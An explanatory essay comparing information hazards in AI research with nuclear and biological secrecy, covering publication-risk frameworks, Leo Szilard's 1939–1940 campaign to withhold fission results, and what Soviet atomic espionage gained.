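# How the Hazards of AI Research Differ from Nuclear and Biological Information Hazards

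## Information hazards and why fields differ in what they withhold

An information hazard is a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) and excludes harm from lies and mistakes. Bostrom's examples include aburglar's knowledge of where a family keeps its money and when they will be home, and a blueprint for a thermonuclear bomb.

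Much of the knowledge that worries governments is also dual-use, meaning that people can use it for good or harm. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, point out that even a finding about how an ordinary medicine works could help someone adapt a germ to resist it. They doubt that anyone can clearly separate out the biology that only a malicious person would want.

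A secret can also get out without any document changing hands. Bostrom separates data hazards, such as a blueprint or the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, from idea hazards, where a well-prepared group needs only the general idea to work out the details. One of his examples is the idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission. He adds that a successful demonstration reveals information too, because it shows everyone else that the thing can be done. He also describes attention hazards. An adversary faces a huge number of possible ways to do harm, and a worried expert who names the best ones shortens the search, even if every fact was already public. Heavy-handed secrecy can have the same effect. Margaret Thatcher's attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom considers a rather dull book, helped make it a bestseller. Lewis and colleagues report that when Western powers publicly renounced germ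 warfare in the Geneva protocols, Japan inferred that they thought such weapons useful, and went on to develop and use its own in the Second World War. These examples are anecdotes. Bostrom was compiling a catalogue and did not estimate how often each hazard occurs or how it compares with the benefits of openness.

### Uranium, viruses and model weights

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, chiefly uranium-235 or plutonium, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, so a weapon builder who uses uranium must enrich it, which means raising that share with an industrial plant full of centrifuges or something equally demanding. Someone who wants to produce a living sample of a pathogen, a virus or microbe that causes disease, from a paper needs a wet laboratory, where people handle cells, liquids and chemicals. They also need tacit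 knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down.

Developers train a modern AI model with software that runs an enormous number of examples through it and adjusts its internal numbers until the outputs improve. Those numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who has a file of them can run the model on suitable hardware. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, takes warehouses of specialised chips. The developer can then let anyone download the weights (an open-weight model) or keep them and sell access through an interface that sends customers' requests to the developer's machines and returns the answers. A developer that hosts its own model can monitor how customers use it and cut them off. If it releases the weights, it cannot recall the copies, and the people who have them can remove the model's safeguards.

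*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) draws the usual contrast between fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, and AI models, which spread cheaply once someone releases the weights or the know-how gets out. The paper asserts this without measurements, and the contrast leaves out the chips that someone had to assemble before there was a model to release.

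### Who gains when a result appears in print

Physicists, virologists and programmers have very different habits about what to publish. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) tried to explain why and work out which habits would suit AI. They wrote after a public quarrel over OpenAI's decision to hold back its GPT-2 language model, in which both sides borrowed arguments from computer security. Their method is to estimate how much a publication helps people who want to misuse a result and how much it helps people trying to stop them, then compare the two.

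Counterfactual possession is the possibility that attackers would have obtained the knowledge without the publication. They might discover it themselves, learn it from other attackers, or wait for a different research group to publish it. Scientists often cite this last possibility as a reason to go ahead, but Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should disregard it and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every laboratory reasons that another will publish anyway, all of them publish. The rule makes sense for a profession that can act together, but it gives less guidance to a single laboratory whose rival will certainly publish next month.

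Absorption capacity is the skill, money and equipment an attacker needs to turn the knowledge into something that works. Here it matters whether attackers read the literature at all, whether a paper contains everything they need or only one piece, and whether they can use defensive knowledge for attacks, as when they learn how to evade a detection system from its design.

The people who benefit most from a publication are able to apply the result but could not have found it on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle band the "Goldilocks zone". Its width depends on what is published. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had the insight, the band extends up to nearly every competent group. If the publication includes a ready-made tool, it extends down to amateurs. An AI release often includes several items with different bands. The scientific idea helps strong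 teams that had not quite reached it, the code helps weaker teams, and the weights help anyone who could not have paid for the training.

Lewis and colleagues reach a similar view from biology and draw a practical rule from it. Scientists can share an easily discovered hazard widely when the plausible enemies are few and sophisticated, because those enemies probably know about it already. But if the plausible enemies are many and unskilled, most of them would never make even an easy discovery themselves, so publishing it gives them knowledge they would otherwise lack.

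Shevlane and Dafoe also consider how much disclosure helps defenders. As with attackers, this depends on whether they would have had the knowledge anyway and whether they have the capacity to use it. It also depends on how many more people would work on a remedy after the disclosure, whether an effective remedy can exist, and what it would take to get it to everyone who needs it. A website owner can change one page of code centrally, which is much easier than persuading millions of households to change their locks.

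Decisions to withhold research should account for the people who could use it to develop defences. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence because no antidote existed. According to Lewis and colleagues, this also excluded most of the laboratories that might have developed one. The secrecy also delayed the discovery that the danger was smaller than it looked. When other groups eventually received the bacteria, their tests contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

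### A software flaw and a centrifuge

On Shevlane and Dafoe's account, publishing a flaw in a popular web browser favours the defence, provided the browser's maker gets a warning first. There is a reason for secrecy, since a novice with the right attack code can exploit the flaw. But the maker can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users over the internet. Attackers may well find the flaw themselves anyway, because new flaws turn up constantly and finding one is easier than making a scientific discovery.

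Suppose an engineer in the 1960s has a good design for a uranium centrifuge. Hardly anyone could use it, since even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons is of practical use only to something like a large state, as Lewis and colleagues note. But the few who could use it include governments with engineers, money and a hostile neighbour. In Shevlane and Dafoe's example of India and Pakistan, publication would have increased each country's ability to destroy the other's cities, and neither could have used the design to protect itself, because it does not help anyone build a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe concede that basic facts about blast and fallout help civil defence, and that a second country's bomb may deter the first, but neither point does much to justify publishing the centrifuge design.

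A fact that almost anyone could abuse can still be the right one to publish if there is a patch for it. Fields with easy, complete fixes have grown used to disclosure, and people keep the habit when they move to other fields. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. Such disclosure was normal in his field, but locksmiths, who had to consider replacing the locks by hand, accused him of irresponsibility.

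### The verdict on AI, and how far it reaches

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that attacks that use AI tend to exploit social habits, which nobody can patch. For example, criminals had recently used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which society would not want to give up. Partnership on AI, which has worked on publication norms with researchers across the field, raises a related problem. A programmer who finds a browser flaw knows which company to warn, but it is unclear whom to warn about a method for making realistic fake video.

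Software that detects AI output offers limited protection because attackers can train their models to evade it, and screening every telephone call would involve surveillance and cause false alarms. The defenders are often large technology companies whose own researchers would probably have made the discovery anyway, so they learn little from its publication.

This argument is conceptual, and its examples are the fake text and fake voices of 2019. Under the same framework, a model that finds software flaws is less worrying than one that helps someone design a pathogen, because engineers can patch software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and leaves open how to change that. But software research can also be dangerous. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues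 that even research with no scientific novelty becomes alarming if it lowers the cost of attacks or lets attackers overwhelm the people doing the patching.

The framework's main analysis covers only deliberate misuse, though an appendix suggests extending it to accidents, where the best remedy may be to repair the technology before release. The analysis also omits the benefits of publication for prosperity, science and public oversight, so a finding that a paper is bad for security is only one input to a decision about publishing it. Many researchers seem to stop well short of such an analysis. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a survey of 54 papers on AI agents for hacking, found that 57 per cent recognised the potential for misuse but only 15 per cent reported a concrete countermeasure, or 33 per cent if generic advice on defence is included.

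More recently, Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turned part of the framework into equations. Commey considers a developer that keeps a dangerous model's weights private while each outside group looks for a substitute by theft, its own research or some other route. If a group finds one at a constant rate of λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that it still has nothing after t years is e^(−λt). If the model is worth q to that group, releasing the weights therefore raises its expected capability after t years by q × e^(−λt).

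Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which mean average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years to get such a model without its release. If the model is equally useful to both, after one year release has added 0.39q to the adversaries and 0.50q to the defenders, so withholding it would have hurt the defenders more. But an opportunist with no other way of getting such a model gains nearly the whole of q, and this can outweigh everything else. Different rates can also reverse the ordering. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversaries after one year.

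This model includes rival developers' releases as one of the routes, the consideration that Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to ignore. Their position is about what a whole field should do, while the model is about what a single act of withholding achieves. The model's equations show which facts one would need, but nobody has measured the rates. Commey compared four release policies over thousands of combinations of assumptions, and tightly controlled access came out best in 7.7 per cent of combinations when the assumptions ranged narrowly and in 32.3 per cent when they ranged widely.

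### What scholars take from nuclear history

AI researchers often borrow ideas from computer security and nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover the early years of a transformative technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

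Hatz finds that writers on AI use the nuclear analogy in three ways. Some borrow concepts from it. "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", for example, adapts mutual assured destruction by proposing that rival powers deter each other from a bid for dominance by threatening each other's AI infrastructure. Others look for warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and these writers conclude that rivals will not accept an AI scheme that locks in one country's lead. Still others use the history to make bold ideas respectable, since serious people in the 1940s proposed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body.

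There are substantial objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. Software is intangible and changes quickly, which makes it hard for inspectors to verify. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the early nuclear programmes. No event has produced agreement about the danger of AI as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. Even researchers who favour controlling AI chips as states control uranium admit that chips are harder to detect and that releasing model weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

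Hatz replies that none of the three uses requires the two technologies to be alike, and that discovering why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That seems right for concepts and bold ideas, but it helps less with secrecy, because a nuclear precedent can show whether withholding something will work for AI only to the extent that the mechanisms match. The works in the review also differ about secrecy. Katja Grace judged that the physicist Leo Szilard's early campaign for it had limited or ambiguous success, Toby Ord stressed how badly Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, and Zaidi and Dafoe argued that secrecy can damage deliberation and trust. The sample is also skewed, because Hatz included only works that engaged with a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI from it, which mostly leaves out people who considered the analogy and decided not to use it.

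### Seven questions for every case

Nobody can rerun nuclear history with the secrets published to find out what would have happened. But we can still ask the same questions about fission, bird flu and language models, and see where the answers differ.

1. **What is the hazardous thing?** A blueprint, a bare idea, a live virus and a file of weights spread in different ways, and a precaution that contains one may do nothing about another.
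2. **What else does a user need?** The answer may be money, tacit knowledge or a physical barrier, meaning a scarce and controllable material or facility without which the knowledge is useless.
3. **How soon do others have it?** The time between one group's discovery and other groups' possession is the secret's shelf life. Independent rediscovery can end it without any leak.
4. **How does it leak?** Spies, departing employees, published papers and paying customers call for different defences.
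5. **From whom must the holder keep it?** A delay that defeats an amateur may barely trouble a rival state.
6. **Do defenders need it?** If they do, every month of secrecy costs them something as well.
7. **Whom does it hurt first?** Talk of attackers and defenders makes it easy to forget the people doing the research, who may be standing next to the hazard when it gets loose.

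## The physicists who tried to withhold fission research, 1939–1940

In the spring of 1939 a few physicists in the United States, most of them émigrés from central Europe, tried to persuade colleagues in four countries to stop publishing research on uranium. They feared Germany would use the research to build a bomb. They did not want the research itself to stop, and within months some of them asked the American government to support more of it.

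Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who led the effort to withhold fission research, had been thinking about a nuclear weapon for more than five years. In 1933, soon after escaping to England from the Nazis, he thought of a chain reaction. A neutron, an uncharged particle from an atom's nucleus, would strike an atom and make it release two more neutrons, which would strike other atoms. He knew of no element that behaved like this, but he patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Weart reconstructed his later campaign for secrecy in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), using the participants' papers and interviews.

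In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian, argues that Szilard never expected his secret weapons patent to stop the Germans. Szilard hoped that the military and technical experts who had to examine it would then pay for experiments, but they didn't. In 1935 he also proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists were cool towards him because they disliked secrecy, suspected that he wanted money from the patent, and correctly thought that his proposed reactions would not work.

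### Three groups in about a week

At the end of 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons can split a uranium nucleus, the process called fission. The news reached American physicists on the evening of 16 January 1939, when a colleague of the Danish physicist Niels Bohr announced it at Princeton, according to *Reminiscences of the Early Days of Fission* by Barschall (1987), who was in the audience.

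According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), only two people had thought of a neutron chain reaction before the discovery of fission became public. One was Leo Szilard, and the other was Lev Landau in the Soviet Union, who had the idea independently in 1934 but made little of it. Once fission was public, Enrico Fermi in New York, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer all saw the possibility within about a week. Szilard wanted to ask Fermi and Joliot-Curie to keep quiet, but he was ill with a bad cold.

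The idea of a chain reaction had stayed rare for years mainly because nobody knew of a nuclear process that could drive one. Szilard had assumed in his patent that such a process existed. Discovering fission was the hard part, and physicists and chemists had produced it in their laboratories for four years without recognizing it. After Hahn published the discovery, the remaining step was easy for any good nuclear physicist, and Szilard could not have kept the chain reaction to himself however discreet he was.

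### The French refusal

Physicists still did not know whether fission released neutrons, or how many. If too few of these neutrons split other nuclei, the reaction would die out. Szilard asked Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University from Fascist Italy, to keep the work secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Fermi thought caution meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

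On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot about the danger of bombs in the hands of certain governments. He suggested that physicists might need to withhold their results, and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, but didn't mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

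Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues at Columbia had just found the same thing. They had sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, and Fermi had reluctantly agreed to ask it to delay printing them. When he heard about the French paper, he said there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He also thought Joliot would have to agree to secrecy if the Americans kept withholding their results, since they could read his but he could not read theirs.

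The promised cable went out on 31 March, signed by the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf. He and Szilard proposed that scientists submit papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised support, and the organisers brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, but the main thing they still lacked was French consent.

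Joliot discussed the request at length with his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski. Weart gives several reasons for their refusal. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. The group needed to be first in order to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They also expected the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. Finally, an American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already made the same discovery, and the French concluded that the secret was out. The Washington group had seen only a few delayed neutrons, a harmless side effect of fission.

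Joliot cabled that he would publish, and on 7 April his group sent *Nature* an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. Columbia's estimate of two had made a chain reaction look barely possible. The true figure is about 2.5, so the French overestimated the prospects. The French paper appeared on 22 April and convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson warned his government. In Germany, scientists wrote separately to the education ministry and the War Office, and a secret project soon followed.

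One refusal was enough to defeat the plan because withholding results worked only if every laboratory did it. A group that held back while Joliot published would lose the credit and still fail to keep the result from Germany. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's rule, researchers should set this problem aside and choose the policy they want for their whole field. Joliot had little reason to do so, since Fermi himself plainly disliked the policy.

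Weart's view that the campaign came "within an inch of success" seems generous. Germans had discovered fission, and *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) shows that the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939, although most nuclear physicists expected a bomb to be a matter for the next generation. Few laboratories could yet count the neutrons that fission released, so a complete pact might have gained some time, though it is hard to say how much.

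### Bohr's case for openness

Bohr, then visiting the United States, objected to secrecy on principle. According to Ord, he believed that science had to be completely open and rise above national disputes, and that secrecy gravely threatened this. He also thought a devastating explosion unlikely, and he expected military experts to learn of any truly important result because the subject was already public.

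Szilard's argument to Fermi also counters Bohr's practical point, because people can know that a chain reaction is possible without knowing the numbers that would justify spending money on one. His scheme met part of Bohr's objection of principle too, since physicists in the cooperating laboratories could still read and criticise each other's work. But it would have divided physicists by country, which Bohr opposed. Bohr still went along with it and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait before publishing.

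### Why the second attempt worked

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard and Albert Einstein had helped bring about a government committee on uranium, and Szilard asked it to do something about secrecy. He suggested paying young physicists extra, because they had more to lose by not publishing than people with established names did. The committee did almost nothing. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

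Szilard had already begun withholding research in February, when he sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how to build a nuclear reactor and asked the editor not to print it. He then persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his thesis, which was already in proof. When Anderson and Fermi measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs, Szilard asked Fermi to keep the number secret, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who had let the Columbia papers go to print a year earlier, took Szilard's side, and Fermi complied.

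In late May Louis Turner at Princeton sent Szilard a paper about uranium-238, the common form of uranium, which cannot itself fuel a bomb. Turner predicted that in a reactor it would absorb neutrons and turn, in several steps, into a new element that could undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied at once, implying that an official effort to withhold papers was under way, and Turner asked the journal to delay publication.

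There was still no official effort to withhold fission research in June 1940, when the *Physical Review* printed a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson reporting that they had made neptunium, which decays into plutonium. They had not noticed the connection with fission, but other physicists had, and protests came from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist newly elected to the National Academy of Sciences, used his seat on one of its bodies to set up a review committee. He asked journals to send the committee their papers on fission, and promised authors that it would eventually publish whatever it withheld, with the original date. Within weeks, American journals were publishing almost nothing sensitive on fission.

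The war did most to change people's minds. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Through the journals, a single committee could now catch papers from physicists whom Szilard had never met. Breit could also use the academy's standing, which Szilard's circle of friends had lacked. Weart stresses that the physicists ran this system without government participation, and Wellerstein told Grace that self-censorship gradually gave way to civilian and then military secrecy between 1939 and 1943.

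### Did the graphite secret mislead Germany?

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Candidates included graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. German scientists gave up on graphite and never obtained enough heavy water. Weart therefore suggested that publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

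Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) disagree, having reexamined the wartime reports in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. Physicists express a nucleus's tendency to absorb neutrons as an area, measured here in millibarns, and a good moderator has a small one. Fermi's secret value for carbon was 3.0 millibarns. In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg got about 7.5, just below the limit of 7.8 that a German colleague had calculated for a working reactor.

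Bothe measured the distance L that neutrons diffused through graphite and calculated the absorption as 1/(3N²σL²), where N is the density of atoms and σ measures how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. His value of σ was about a fifth too low, which made the calculated absorption too high. Fermi used nearly the same wrong value, and Park and colleagues think he got a good answer in 1940 only because other errors cancelled out this one. Bothe's graphite also contained boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. He looked for impurities by burning a sample and testing the ash, but much of the boron escapes during burning. Fermi ran the same test that month and was just as puzzled.

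Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew Bothe's sample had been impure but judged that nobody could make purer carbon in practice. German steelmakers were desperate for coke, the raw material of graphite, and imports of cleaner American coke had stopped in January 1940. The Americans made purer graphite with an unusually pure coke from Pennsylvania, hotter furnaces and the highest wartime priority.

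This is good evidence that one bad measurement did not decide the matter, but Fermi's number could still have been useful to Germany. Werner Heisenberg, a leading figure in the German project, had predicted a value of 3 in 1939. Seeing an American experiment confirm it might have kept his colleagues interested in graphite for longer, though they would still have needed the coke. Ord, who accepts the older story of a German mistake, adds that Soviet scientists published a correct assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940 and that nobody who needed it seems to have noticed.

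### Published facts and conspicuous silence

Keeping Turner's paper secret gained very little time, since the Germans worked out the plutonium route in July 1940, about two months after he did. The British did so in early 1941. The Germans later looked for plutonium itself, but had no neutron source strong enough to make a detectable amount.

The neptunium paper that caused such alarm was, in Ord's account, largely overlooked abroad. Soviet scientists used it only in 1943, after their spies had told them about plutonium. Germany may be an exception, since the plutonium idea emerged there a month after the paper appeared. The Soviet case still fits Bostrom's point about attention, because even a fact in a famous journal can be of little use to an adversary who does not yet know why it matters.

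Soviet physicists read foreign work on fission. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* argued for military research on atomic energy, and most of the recent papers it relied on had been published abroad. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (1990), a letter to the magazine *Physics Today*, recounts that the physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin in April 1942 after finding no mention of fission in recent American, British or German journals. He had guessed correctly that the work had become secret. Ord dates a similar inference to 1940, when the names of prominent physicists began to disappear from the journals, and doubts that the Americans could realistically have prevented it. A rival could infer from the silence that serious people thought a bomb might be feasible, which was among the most valuable secrets.

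### How much Szilard achieved

Szilard was trying to delay Germany while the Allies went ahead, so his secrecy could succeed if it slowed the Germans more than it slowed his own side. People who propose stopping AI research everywhere need everyone to comply.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, commissioned Katja Grace to examine whether Szilard deserves his reputation for foresight. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions and says that nobody had separately vetted them. She found that the patent did not keep the idea secret or interest the military, but that Szilard did cause physicists to withhold many sensitive results. On balance he probably slowed the German project, though this may not have mattered much because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The summary also says that the secrecy effort largely ended with Joliot's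 refusal, which is hard to reconcile with the papers that Szilard and Breit held back in 1940.

Wellerstein considers the censorship campaign Szilard's most important contribution, ahead of the famous letter to President Roosevelt that Einstein signed. The campaign got physicists used to having their papers reviewed for security, and the wartime bomb project inherited the practice. The people who built the system expected it to be temporary, but some of the bomb secrets never came out. APS News (2024) describes a 1946 request to release research withheld during the war, made when the Army wanted to relax its restrictions.

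## What Soviet atomic espionage gained, 1941–1949

Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the American Army's bomb programme, and its main weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, despite the military secrecy that had replaced the physicists' own censorship. They sent the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material, and on 29 August 1949 it tested a near copy of the bomb that had destroyed Nagasaki four years earlier. The usual estimate is that the spies brought this test forward by one to two years.

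### Who passed what

Ord compiled a list of the main deliveries, largely from the historian Richard Rhodes. With some additions from other histories, it looks like this:

| Date | Who | What Moscow received |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1941 | John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister | A summary of the MAUD report, in which British physicists judged a uranium bomb feasible |
| March 1943 | Probably Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British programme | News that reactors can run on natural uranium and will make plutonium for a bomb |
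| Spring 1943 | An unidentified physicist, code name "Perseus" | 237 summaries of secret American papers |
| 1944–1945 | Fuchs, the physicist Theodore Hall and the engineer Russell McNutt | Methods of separating uranium-235, and plans of the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee |
| Late 1944 to October 1945 | Hall and Fuchs separately, with details from the machinist David Greenglass | The design of the plutonium implosion bomb |
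| 1945 | Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in Canada | 162 micrograms of uranium-235 |

Some of the dates are uncertain. According to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, the detailed plan of the implosion bomb went to the head of the Soviet project in October 1945, but the Soviet bomb's chief designer remembered sketches arriving before the first American test in July.

The MAUD committee, six physicists whom the British government had asked to find out whether an atomic bomb was possible, concluded in July 1941 that one could be made with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. Cairncross's summary reached Moscow that autumn, and nobody acted on it. According to the historian David Holloway in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), this was because the German army was driving towards Moscow and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the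 secret police, suspected that material this good was a trap. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist whom Stalin put in charge of the research, first saw the report in late 1942. He judged that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought.

The KGB, as it was later called, achieved very little inside the United States until 1944, the historian John Earl Haynes explains in the same museum's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017). American security officers removed people on suspicion alone. When they learned that one chemist was meeting a Soviet officer, the Army called him up and posted him to rural Canada. But the security officers were looking mainly for German spies and ranked the Soviet Union, an ally, behind Germany, Japan and Italy.

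Then the KGB had some luck. Britain sent Fuchs, a German communist who had fled the Nazis, to join the American work. Hall, who was 19, went looking for Soviet intelligence while on leave from Los Alamos and had trouble finding it. The Army drafted Greenglass, whose brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, already ran a Soviet spy network, and happened to send him to Los Alamos. All three were communists and spied mainly out of conviction. Hall also thought an American monopoly on the bomb was dangerous, as he wrote in a statement quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*.

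### Why an implosion design was worth stealing

A bomb needs a critical mass, enough fissile material to keep a chain reaction going. The material has to come together very fast, because it heats up and flies apart once the reaction starts. This is fairly easy with uranium-235. A gun inside the bomb fires one piece of uranium into another, and together they exceed the critical mass.

A gun brings the pieces of a plutonium bomb together too slowly, because plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-240, whose nuclei split spontaneously and release neutrons. These neutrons start the chain reaction before the pieces have fully come together, and the bomb fizzles. The scientists at Los Alamos instead used implosion, in which explosives surround a ball of plutonium and squeeze it from all sides at once. The critical mass falls with the square of the density, so doubling the density cuts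 the plutonium needed to a quarter. The squeeze has to be very even, so the designers had to shape the explosives into lenses that focus the blast inwards. They also had to put an initiator, a small source of neutrons, at the centre.

This was hard enough that Ord doubts the Americans would have managed it in time without three particular experts. According to Holloway, the Soviet physicists also had no plutonium to test in 1944, so the problem of spontaneous fission was completely new to them when Fuchs reported it. Without his warning, they might have designed a gun-type plutonium bomb and discovered the mistake only after their reactors had produced some plutonium.

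### The secret that a bomb would work

Until 1945, no government knew whether a bomb was worth the money. In 1939 a French physicist published an estimate of the critical mass in tons. Less than a year later, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Britain calculated "a pound or two". Ord compares a government to a bidder in an auction where the losers also pay, since it could spend a fortune and get no weapon. A government that knows a bomb is feasible can spend with much more confidence.

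Soviet physicists had worked out some of this themselves. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton calculated a critical mass of 10 kilograms, but the German invasion interrupted their work before they could publish it. They relied heavily on a paper Peierls had published in a British journal. Peierls later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish it.

The stolen reports strengthened the case for a bomb, but Stalin's response was modest. Holloway estimates that the Soviet project had at most about a thousand people in early 1945. That May, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only about 400 more for Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin turned the project into a crash programme, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people.

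The most valuable secret was probably that an atomic bomb could be built, but the spies were only partly responsible for revealing it, because the Americans also did so when they used the bomb. Something similar happened with the hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists recommended developing one in the summer of 1949, but Beria did not act until President Truman publicly announced an American hydrogen bomb programme early in 1950. Beria then had decrees ready for Stalin within weeks.

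### Plutonium and the shortage of ore

The stolen papers of 1943 were more useful to Kurchatov because they changed what his laboratory worked on. Soviet physicists had only considered reactors in which uranium and moderator form a uniform mixture, and had correctly calculated that such a reactor would need enriched uranium. This seemed to put reactors out of reach. When they learned that the British and Americans were planning to use natural uranium, they looked at other arrangements and almost immediately found the right one, lumps of uranium spaced in a lattice. They also learned that the reactor would make plutonium, which German and British physicists had worked out for themselves.

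Britain and the United States tried to corner the world's uranium, and by the end of the war they controlled about 90 per cent of the high-grade ore. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, following the historian Michael Gordin, explains that this made plutonium especially valuable to the Soviet Union, because its low-grade ore was good enough for making plutonium in a reactor. Extracting enough uranium-235 from that ore for a gun-type bomb would have been slower and more expensive. The attempt to control uranium might have worked much better if Britain and the United States had also kept the plutonium route secret.

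Plutonium was easier to separate because chemists could extract it from used reactor fuel, whereas uranium-235 is chemically identical to the uranium around it. Plutonium bombs did not need less ore, however. Ord's figures for the American programme are about 10 tonnes of natural uranium for each uranium-235 bomb, and about 500 tonnes for a plutonium programme that produced several bombs. The Soviet Union pursued both routes and had no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

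The plutonium route probably saved the Soviets more time than anything else the spies supplied. The implosion design was second, because it would have been useless without plutonium.

### Two designs that matched

Stolen designs can be fake, as Beria had suspected of Cairncross's material, and the Soviet scientists believed they could be killed if a test failed. Fuchs and Hall each supplied the implosion design without knowing about the other. Because their accounts matched, it was much less likely that American counterintelligence had planted the design. Greenglass provided a third account from the workshop. Haynes considers multiple sources ideal because a single source can exaggerate or be a double agent.

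The Soviet physicists still checked everything. Khariton, who became the bomb's chief designer, told Higgins decades later in *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb* that the spies had sent sketches but not all the calculations, so his team repeated the calculations to rule out disinformation. The matching sources were most useful as a reason to begin this work, and less useful for shortening it.

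Espionage also exposed the Soviet Union to the Americans' honest mistakes. In 1948 Fuchs passed on Edward Teller's early concept for a hydrogen bomb, which Khariton later called "all wrong". One Soviet group received this information, but another, which included Andrei Sakharov, did not. Sakharov devised the design that the Soviet Union tested in 1953, and Holloway has found no evidence that intelligence contributed to it.

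### The Smyth Report

Within a week of Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and was strict about security, had commissioned it. The report covered isotope separation, reactors and plutonium production, but left out implosion and some other technical details.

Groves expected secrets to start leaking as his scientists went home and reporters questioned them. With an official account, people could talk freely about anything in it, and the government could prosecute those who revealed more. He also worried that uncontrolled leaks would start a fight among scientists that would end up in Congress. Others felt that citizens of a democracy ought to know about such an important weapon, and that the Soviet Union could easily obtain most of the information anyway.

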